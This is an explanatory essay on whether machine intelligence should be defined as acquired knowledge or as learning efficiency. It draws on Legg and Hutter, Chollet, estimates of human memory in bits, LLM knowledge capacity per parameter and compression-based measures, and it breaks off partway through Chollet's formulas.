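# Defining machine intelligence as acquired knowledge or as the efficiency of acquiring and using it

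## What the two kinds of definition measure

Researchers do not agree on a definition of machine intelligence. Some definitions equate a system's intelligence with the facts, methods and solutions it already has available. Others equate it with how efficiently the system learns and uses what it has learned. The difference rarely matters in everyday talk about people, since fast learners usually end up knowing a lot. It matters a great deal for forecasts of how fast machine intelligence will grow, because how much a machine knows can be almost unrelated to how efficiently it learns and uses that knowledge.

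*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes two machines that show how much the two kinds of definition differ. One is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers built an enormous amount of chess knowledge into it, and it plays nothing else. The other is a very simple learning program that starts with an empty table. Each time it acts, it records in the table what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. When the same observation comes up again, it usually picks the action with the best record, but one time in ten it picks at random.

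Suppose both machines play a guessing game, which also comes from Legg and Hutter. In each round someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. If the coins nearly always land heads, the table learner will eventually settle on guessing two, while Deep Blue will make no progress however long the game lasts. Which machine is more intelligent depends on the quantity we choose to measure. Deep Blue holds far more information, but the table learner, a program that a student could write in an afternoon, gains more from a new game.

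### Three quantities

The two kinds of definition involve at least three quantities. Knowledge stock is the task-relevant information a system holds at a given time, whether in its memory, files or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Skill is how well a system performs a particular task now, however it came to do so. Learning efficiency is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

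Whether a machine has become more intelligent also depends on the definition. If IBM's engineers spent a year loading more opening moves into Deep Blue while the table learner filled its table, both machines would have a larger stock of knowledge, and both would probably play their own game better. Neither would be better at learning, because Deep Blue would still have no learning procedure and the table learner's would be unchanged.

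Suppose the learner's table is erased and its design is changed so that it also records its previous moves. Legg and Hutter describe a game that gives a reward only when the player alternates between "up" and "down". The redesigned learner can master this game, but the original cannot because its table has no place for its last move. Right after the change, the learner knows less than it did before but has better prospects of learning. Its intelligence has therefore fallen if intelligence means acquired knowledge, and risen if it means the efficiency of acquiring and using knowledge.

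Learning efficiency is the hardest of the three to observe, because a good score can come from either priors or experience. A prior is information about a task that a system has before it starts learning that task, and experience is information it receives while learning. In the coin game, a designer might give the learner a prior by telling it in advance that the coins favor heads, and the tosses it then observes are its experience. A learner with the right prior guesses well from the first round, so anyone who looks only at the score will mistake it for a fast learner.

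Changing the task helps to separate acquired knowledge from the efficiency of acquiring and using it, because it tests generalization, which means performing well in situations that differ from those learned from. Kasparov and Deep Blue looked about equally good at ordinary chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

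### Both ideas are old

The disagreement predates computers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some emphasize knowledge, as when the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon in 1921 defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Others emphasize learning. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, broadly belongs in this second group. Several definitions cover both. S. S. Colvin counted a person as intelligent who "has learned, or can learn" to adjust to the environment, and the American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire and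 apply knowledge.

Individual researchers have sometimes used both kinds of definition. In 1991 Roger Schank wrote that intelligence "means getting better over time". Three years later he and a co-author wrote that a person's intelligence lies in what the person knows. The psychologist Ackerman (1996) quotes that line with approval in *Adult Intelligence*.

Legg and Hutter object to Henmon that a library contains a lot of knowledge, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. They answer that information counts as knowledge only if something can use it for a purpose. This is a fair point against counting books, and it is why the definition of knowledge stock includes the words "relevant to tasks". The objection is weaker against defining intelligence as knowledge than it first appears, because a defender can require that the system be able to use what it holds.

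Woodrow's definition raises a different question, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts faster, but the adult avoids mistakes that the child will make. Legg and Hutter attribute the disagreement to time scale, meaning whether the agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They think that immediate success mostly reflects experience, and that eventual success may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. By intelligence they mean something in between, the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

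### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Psychologists faced this choice as soon as they began testing people. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published the first modern intelligence test in 1905, distinguished a "psychological" method, which tests processes such as memory and abstract reasoning, from a "pedagogical" method, which tests what a person knows. Ackerman recounts that they chose the psychological method because they wanted to predict how children would do in elementary school whatever their family background, and that most later tests used it too.

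The terms "fluid intelligence" and "crystallized intelligence" date from the 1940s. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had found that brain injuries in adults could leave vocabulary high while other abilities fell. At a 1941 conference, he proposed that intellectual development has two parts: direct intellectual power, which peaks around adolescence and then slowly declines, and "a store of solutions" for common problems, which that power builds up and which can outlast it. Raymond Cattell published a closely similar theory in 1943. In Cattell's terms, fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which no learned answer is available, and crystallized intelligence is ability that rests on acquired knowledge. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the two men's letters to each other and concluded that Cattell had adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it. Cattell maintained that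 he had reached it independently.

Crystallized intelligence corresponds fairly well to knowledge stock plus the skills that rest on it. Fluid intelligence corresponds less closely to learning efficiency. A person who solves an unfamiliar pattern puzzle in two minutes displays fluid intelligence, but the puzzle doesn't measure how much that person would improve over fifty puzzles with feedback. Legg and Hutter criticize most standard intelligence tests as static because they pose one-off problems, and say that someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner would give feedback after every attempt and observe how the person adapts. Such tests cost more and are more open to examiner bias. With machines, the examiner can be a program, which removes most of the difficulty.

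Ackerman, by contrast, emphasizes knowledge. The Binet-Simon tests predict success in school well, but success in college and at work much less well. Ackerman argues that this is because adults rarely meet a completely novel problem. Experts differ from novices mainly in experience and the knowledge they have gained from it, and much less in their basic mental processes. Ackerman also points to AI, where researchers had by then dropped the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to handle any well-defined problem, in favor of expert systems filled with knowledge of one domain.

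How adults of different ages compare then depends on the definition. *Intelligence Redefined*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, puts the traditional peak of intelligence at about 25. It also reports a 1999 study of more than 200 adults in which Ackerman and a colleague found that middle-aged adults knew more than young adults in most areas, but not in physical science. Ackerman argues that middle-aged adults may be at least as intelligent as 18-year-olds if tests give credit for knowledge acquired after high school.

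### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter's own definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It measures skill across as many tasks as possible, rather than acquired knowledge or the efficiency of acquiring and using it. Turning this into a number requires two ideas from information theory.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits.

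The algorithmic complexity of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print a zero a million times. A string that records a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no pattern that a program could exploit, so the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string, and the complexity is about a million bits. Switching to another programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

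Legg and Hutter treat each task as an environment, written $\mu$, which sends observations and rewards to the agent, written $\pi$, in response to its actions. They then define the agent's universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in chess but almost none elsewhere, and chess carries little weight because it is fairly complex. The table learner collects some reward in many simple environments,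 so Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue.

Learning efficiency affects this score, although the formula has no term for it. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it loses reward until it finds out. How much it loses depends on the horizon. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while a second spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. At these rates the second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. But an agent built with suitable priors would skip the exploration and beat both. A higher $\Upsilon$ can therefore come from more built-in knowledge or from better learning, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

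No program can compute $K$ exactly, so any real test can only approximate the score. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decision making across many environments, but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The choice of weights affects how systems rank, and with enough weight on chess, Deep Blue would rank first.

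"Intelligence" may cover several concepts that no single number can measure. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) recalls the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's finding that rival definitions of probability mostly described different concepts. Some people used the word for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others for long-run frequency, and Carnap held that no broader concept covered both. Chen is more hopeful about intelligence and, after comparing six families of definition, including learning efficiency, proposes a single definition based on prediction.

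### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The ambiguity in forecasts goes back to the argument that started the discussion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

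The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build successors that are better at making further improvements. For example, a coding system writes a better coding system, which then writes an even better one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

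Good defines the machine by what it can do, so his argument starts from skill, but he doesn't specify which quantity explodes. A "better" machine could hold more knowledge, learn more from the same experience, or run faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats an explosion of speed as separate from an explosion of intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) illustrates the difference with the computer scientist Toby Walsh's remark that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Walsh also objects that it isn't clear how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode.

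Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, observes that Good's claim most naturally assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Thorstad grants the assumption for the sake of argument and mentions François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills as one way to make the concept precise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a version of Good's argument but concedes that its success depends on how intelligence is measured. If a quantity doubles with each generation of machines, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the same history can look explosive when measured by the quantity and steady when measured by its logarithm.

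Chalmers repairs the argument by dropping the word "intelligence". His version requires a capacity G such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. Programming ability might serve as G, and some specific kind of reasoning as H. This makes the argument more precise but also harder to establish, because whether H rises with G is a separate factual question for each H. In Good's version, skill at designing machines plays the role of G. That skill could rise because each generation of machines knows more or because each learns better, and the argument gives no reason to expect knowledge and learning ability to grow at the same rate.

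## Measuring intelligence as knowledge counted in bits

Knowledge is easier to measure than learning ability, at least in principle, because information already has a unit. But "the brain stores a billion bits" can refer to storage space, the information left after compression, or the useful information. Published estimates for the human brain range from about a billion bits to nearly a million times that, largely because researchers counted different things.

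### Storage, compressed information and useful information

Raw storage is the number of bits a device can hold. A one-terabyte disk can hold 8 trillion bits, regardless of its contents. Compressed information is what remains after a program has removed every repetition and pattern, and its theoretical minimum is the algorithmic complexity of the contents. Useful information is the part that helps with some task, and only this part belongs to a system's knowledge stock.

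A disk's capacity, the compressed size of its contents and the useful knowledge it holds can differ enormously. If a one-terabyte disk is full of zeros, it holds almost no information after compression. If it is full of random binary digits, it holds 8 trillion bits even after compression, but no useful knowledge. If it contains only the text of English Wikipedia, most of the disk is empty and the text compresses well, but of the three versions, only this one holds useful knowledge.

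Compressed information is also hard to measure. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the computer scientist Mahoney gives the example of a billion bytes of zeros encrypted with a standard cipher and the key "foobar". One sentence describes the result completely, but it looks random to anyone without the key, and compressing it would require guessing the key or breaking the cipher. In practice, the shortest version anyone has found gives only an upper limit on the amount of information in the data.

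### How much a person remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used memory experiments rather than anatomy to estimate how much people remember. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, that can detect even a vague memory. For example, someone who can reliably identify the one familiar picture among eight has retained three bits. Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to subtract what anyone could have guessed, and then divided the bits retained by the study time.

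Landauer found that people learned about two bits per second from every kind of material tested. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 3 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer made several estimates, using measured rates of both learning and forgetting, and they clustered around $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The main caveat is in the title of Landauer's 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

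A limit on how fast people take in information also limits how much they can remember. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 10 bits per second, even for memory champions. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains about 226 bits, and the 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds to inspect one, or about 18 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits.

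People also inherit information. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list post about recursive self-improvement, Mahoney (2008) compares $10^9$ bits of learned knowledge with $10^{15}$ synapses (the connections between brain cells) and only $10^7$ bits of genetic information. On these figures, the brain has a million synapses for each bit learned, and people learn 100 times as much as they inherit. Mahoney lists the comparison as an argument that people have enough capacity to understand their own code. Zheng and Meister allow the genome up to $6 \times 10^9$ bits, more than Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers. They call this a vast overestimate, since it treats each of the genome's 3 billion bases as if it controlled a separate feature of the brain's wiring. Still, the two genetic figures differ so much that bit counts alone can't show how much of human ability comes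 from priors and how much from experience.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this information would compress to about $10^{10}$ bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives an upper limit of about $10^{11}$ bits. After a reader brought up Kim Peek, a savant who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes called that limit shaky and felt more comfortable with $10^{12}$.

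*Information storage in the brain*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a far larger figure of 10 to 100 terabytes. The group counts synapses and assumes that each stores about one byte (8 bits). It warns that a synapse may store more or less, that some appear to store nothing, and that synapses don't seem to be independent of one another. The one-byte assumption has some basis. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* reports that researchers found synapses in about 26 distinguishable sizes, and a choice among 26 sizes can encode 4.7 bits.

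| What the figure counts | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What people can show that they remember | about $10^9$ | Landauer |
| The most a person could take in over 100 years | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | Zheng and Meister |
| Information in the cortex (upper limit) | $10^{11}$, later $10^{12}$ | Byrnes |
| Synapses, at one byte each | $8 \times 10^{13}$ to $8 \times 10^{14}$ | AI Impacts |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 80,000, but they don't really conflict. Landauer measured what people can retrieve from memory, while AI Impacts measured the space that might hold memories. The brain could easily need far more synapses than it has bits of knowledge. Byrnes suggests that a stored fact may need 1,000 synapses if it has to feed 1,000 calculations, and that each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately.

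Spare capacity may also help with learning. Byrnes compares it to a scratchpad where the brain tracks a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their "hardware" has much more capacity than their memories need. If so, most of the bits in AI Impacts' figure contribute to how efficiently people learn and use knowledge, and counting them as knowledge would be a mistake.

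### How much a language model stores

Researchers can control every word a language model reads, whereas they have to infer what information a person has taken in. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to generate short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. The program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and added the city where the employer has its headquarters. A reader can't work out a person's employer from the other facts, so a model can get it right consistently only by storing it.

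Because the facts are chosen at random, their information can also be measured in bits. Picking one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits, and picking one of 67,200 birth dates takes about 16. Adding one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities and one of 100 majors brings the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

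The experimenters then find out how many of these bits the model has learned by looking at its loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct text. The number of bits stored per parameter (that is, per weight) is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ is the number of parameters, $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses on the name and on the attributes are $p_1$ and $p_2$. $e^{p_2}$ is roughly the number of combinations that the model still treats as plausible given the name. Before any learning, this number equals $S_0$, so the second term is zero. If the model predicts every attribute correctly with certainty, $p_2$ is zero and the second term counts the full 47 bits or so per person.

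Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across many model sizes and kinds of data. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the biographies of roughly 4 million people. The model could answer questions such as when a person was born and, after further training, compare two people's birthdays, so it wasn't merely storing the text word for word. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined.

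Reaching 2 bits took 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures dropped by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like printing "wikipedia.org" above every Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure with simpler data. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so anything a model could predict about a particular string had to come from memory. For each model, they increased the amount of data until the number of memorized bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra storage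 held no extra information about the data.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that no universal constant describes how many bits a model can store per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models memorized random labels at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examines adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. The best result was 2.00 bits per parameter, a lower bound. On some smaller models, the measured value for the largest dataset was zero because the training budget ran out before the adapter had learned any sequence well enough to count.

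Capacity also falls when the weights are stored at low enough precision. Allen-Zhu and Li could cut each weight to 8 bits without losing knowledge, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the biography experiment with weights limited to as few as three possible values, and reports that in some runs knowledge collapsed, with the number of stored bits fluctuating between low and partial levels. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary small models, which still wrote rare words that they could no longer define after their weights were heavily rounded.

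### An 8-billion-parameter model next to a person

A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can store 16 billion bits of knowledge at 2 bits per parameter, or about 29 billion at 3.6 bits. This is 16 to 29 times Landauer's estimate for a person. At 32 bits per parameter, the model's file takes up 256 billion bits, so its capacity for knowledge is only 6 to 11 percent of its raw storage.

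The comparison makes it hard to argue that language models fall short of people in some respects because they can't store enough facts. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3, a model from 2020, held about 100 times as much linguistic and factual information as an adult, but says that people were still better at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". It is also plausible that a small model knows more facts than any one person, given how many subjects it can answer questions about.

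Researchers reached the model's capacity figures with artificial data and a lot of repetition, whereas Landauer estimated what people retain from ordinary life. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model knows 16 to 29 times as much as a person. A model that has seen most of its facts only 100 times, in text full of junk, will hold much less. Landauer's figure also leaves out motor skills, which the model doesn't have.

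The ratio also depends heavily on the denominator. The same model holds about half to nearly all of what Zheng and Meister think a person could take in over a century, 2 or 3 percent of Byrnes's revised upper limit, and less than 0.04 percent of AI Impacts' lowest figure. Forecasters who agree about machines could therefore place the date when machines match the brain's knowledge in the past or well in the future, depending on which estimate for the brain they use.

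Counting weights can also underestimate a system's stock of knowledge, which includes any files it can consult. If the 8-billion-parameter model can search a copy of Wikipedia, it has access to far more information than its weights can hold. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) studies the related question of how supplying relevant text during training changes where the information about a task ends up.

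### Compression as a measure of intelligence

A different tradition measures how well a system compresses text, rather than how many bits it holds. This works because a good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a program that predicts the next letter of a text. The sender can then use short codes for letters the program considers likely and long codes for surprising ones. A letter with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a letter with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. In general, a letter takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, where $P$ is the probability the program gave it. Arithmetic coding can compress a whole text to within a bit or so of the sum of these values. Training a language model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*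 (2024) points out.

*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed that a machine has artificial intelligence if it can compress English to 1.3 bits per character or less. This matches an upper limit that other researchers had obtained by asking people to guess or bet on the next character. Mahoney argued that predicting how "Roses are" continues takes the same knowledge of the world as answering the question "What are roses?" Mahoney's answer to the objection that people are very bad at compressing files is that the hard part is judging which sentences are likely, which people do well. Turning those judgments into codes is bookkeeping that computers are very good at.

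The proposal led to the Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter funds to reward programs that compress a sample of Wikipedia. The accompanying benchmark uses one gigabyte of text. At about one bit per character, that text would shrink to roughly $10^9$ bits, the same as Landauer's estimate for a person. Mahoney estimates that people process about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime.

The rules add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. Otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text inside the program and "compress" it to nothing. Mahoney chose not to use more text because, with a vast sample, a program could estimate how likely a sentence is by counting how often it had appeared, whereas people can judge sentences they have never seen by applying rules. The contest therefore rewards programs that learn a lot from a limited amount of text and penalizes those that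 include a large stock of outside knowledge.

Modern language models would do badly under these rules, although they predict text very well. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which is 16 times the size of the file it would have to compress. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that when the score includes the model's size, the best size depends on the amount of data, and making the model bigger beyond that point worsens the score. When the model's size was left out, large models that had learned only from text were competitive with standard compression programs even on images and audio.

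In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on standard tests. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode text, without counting the model's parameters, and found a nearly linear relation between this measure and test scores. The correlation, which is negative because fewer bits mean better compression, was -0.95 for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and about -0.88 for HellaSwag, which tests common sense. For MMLU, a broad exam, it was -0.89, and it strengthened to -0.93 when the text to compress came from textbooks.

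These correlations are very strong, but we can't tell from them what the models have in common. A model with more parameters and more training will usually predict text better and do better on tests, whether the improvement comes from more facts or from better general rules. The closest match was with a trivia test, which fits the idea that stored facts account for a good deal of the improvement, though the differences between the tests are small. The textbook result also suggests that compression predicts performance best when the text resembles the test. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated computer code as natural language, even though code has strict syntax and explicit structures such as functions. It re-examines whether the relationship is linear for code.

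Compressing data well is different from storing many bits. A program of a few hundred characters can generate the digits of pi for as long as it runs, so it compresses a billion digits almost perfectly while containing very little information. A file that lists those digits is enormous but can't supply the next one. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies allow no such shortcut, because their facts are random and can only be compressed by storing them. Ordinary text lies between these cases, so a model can score well on compression by knowing the facts a text mentions or by having learned the patterns it follows.

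Morris and colleagues separate these two sources by subtracting what a strong reference model, trained on much more data, could predict anyway. For example, a model that correctly completes a calculation such as $2^{100}$ may have done the arithmetic rather than memorized the answer. When they trained models on real text, memorization of specific passages rose until the models reached capacity. With more data, memorization fell and the models began to learn general patterns instead. Counting only memorized specifics would therefore have shown the models' knowledge shrinking as they got better at generalizing.

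Some philosophers doubt that compression amounts to understanding, since a program that makes .zip files doesn't understand them. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) answers that even a .zip program is sensitive to some structure in the text, and that what matters is how much someone can predict from the compressed version. In the paper's example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe and a stenographer both compress information, but only Brahe's kind of compression makes the heavens easier to understand. On this view, a compression score doesn't show what a system has understood, because the same reduction in size can come from structure in the world or from structure in how people write it down.

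### The case for counting knowledge, and its limits

The best argument for equating intelligence with knowledge is that knowledge can be counted and others can check the count. Researchers have repeated the biography experiments on new models. The link between a model's size and its knowledge is reliable enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many parameters a proprietary model has from how many facts it can recall.

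Amounts of knowledge can also be added together in a way that two students' learning efficiencies can't. A model that learns a million biographies and then a million unrelated ones has twice as many facts, provided that it has enough capacity and doesn't forget. And knowledge is close to what makes experts valuable. A patient with a rare disease would usually prefer a doctor who already knows the treatment to one who could learn it quickly. Ackerman wants intelligence tests for adults to give credit for what they know for much the same reason.

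This definition has trouble with copies. A thousand copies of a model contain almost no more information than one, because a short program can make the other 999. Yet they can do a thousand times as many tasks at once. A defender of the definition may accept this, since a second copy of a book adds no knowledge to a library. But a forecaster who measures machine intelligence this way will miss one of the easiest ways to increase what machines can do.

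Counting compressed bits also leaves out the computation needed to use the knowledge. The rules of chess fit on a page, and with enough computing time, the best move in every position can be worked out from them. A table of all those moves would add almost nothing to the algorithmic complexity of the rules, because a short program could in principle generate it. Yet the table would make a beginner who knew only the rules unbeatable.

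Finally, some bits are much more useful than others. Memorizing the order of a shuffled deck takes 226 bits, which are useless after the next shuffle. Zheng and Meister describe an experiment in which scientists raised kittens in a room with vertical stripes. They calculate that the kittens learned only about 3 bits about which angles to expect, but these were enough to change the wiring of their visual cortex. A defender of counting bits could weight each bit by how much it improves performance. The total would then depend on which tasks someone chose, as Legg and Hutter's score does, and it would measure skill more than knowledge.

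## Measuring intelligence as learning efficiency

The best-known attempt to measure learning efficiency is *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. In his measure, prior knowledge counts against a system. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

### How developers can buy skill

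Chollet starts by observing that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task without making it better at handling anything new. If they know the task in advance, they can build the solution into the system, as IBM's engineers largely did with Deep Blue. If they have unlimited training data, they can show a crude learner nearly every situation it will ever meet.

Skill is fair evidence of learning ability in people, because nobody is born knowing how to play chess, but the same inference fails for machines. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog commentary on Chollet's paper, says that some people expected a strong chess program to need all the mental skills that human players use. The method that worked looks ahead through possible moves, skips those that cannot affect the choice, and is of little use for tasks unlike chess.

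OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, needed 45,000 years' worth of play to beat strong human players. Within days, people who had practiced could beat it. A blog post estimates that professional players have spent less than ten years on the game.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalize. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests that grew out of the paper, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

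### Tasks, intelligent systems and skill programs

Chollet's formal definition involves a task and an intelligent system. The task produces situations, scores each response and returns some feedback. In a video game, for example, the screen is the situation and a button press is the response.

The intelligent system produces a skill program, which plays the game by turning situations into responses. The program's skill is distinct from the intelligence of the system that produced it. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program.

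During the training phase, the two interact in a loop:

1. The task presents a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program, which responds.
3. The task scores the response and sends feedback.
4. The system updates itself, the task moves on to its next state, and the loop repeats.

Chollet calls the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When training ends, the system produces a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program performs the task without the system, and its score is the skill that the system has achieved. The program can store information as it runs, but the system can no longer rewrite it.

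### Generalization difficulty

A system that only has to repeat what it did in training hasn't shown much intelligence, so Chollet needs a measure of how much the evaluation differs from the training. The measure uses algorithmic complexity, $H$, and its conditional version, $H(x \mid y)$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ given $y$ as input. This length is close to zero if $y$ contains everything needed to write down $x$.

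The generalization difficulty of a task is

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Here $Sol$ is the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen skill level, $\theta$, during evaluation. $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. The ratio is the share of $Sol$ that $TrainSol$ does not supply.

Suppose the shortest program that plays the later levels of a game well is 1,000 bits long. The shortest program that masters the early levels supplies some of those bits, but 600 are still missing because the later levels contain new obstacles. The generalization difficulty is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The difficulty would be 0 if the early-level program also worked on the later levels, and 1 if it were no help at all.

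Chollet's paper treats the shortest program that fits the training data as the one that fails to generalize. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor, which recommends simple hypotheses. Chollet's paper explains the claim with a small example. A learner sees two points on a line, one at -0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". A short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits both. The next point is at -0.1 and is labeled "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that isn't needed to fit past data.

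This version of generalization difficulty ignores what the developers have built in. If they knew about the new obstacles and wrote in a way around them, the later levels would be new to the training data but not to the system. Chollet therefore defines a second version, which also gives the system's initial state for free:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\ IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$IS_0$ is the intelligent system at the start of training. The full formula for intelligence uses $IS_0$, so a task counts as difficult only if neither the training data nor the developers have already supplied the answer.

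### Priors and experience

Chollet measures priors as the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the 1,000-bit solution would take only 900 bits to write down given the initial system, the system's priors are 0.1. A value of 0 means the system starts with no relevant information, and 1 means it already contains the solution. Irrelevant knowledge doesn't count, so a system isn't penalized in a jumping game for knowing every capital city.

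Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Chollet adds it up step by step:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t \left[H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t,\ data_t)\right]$$

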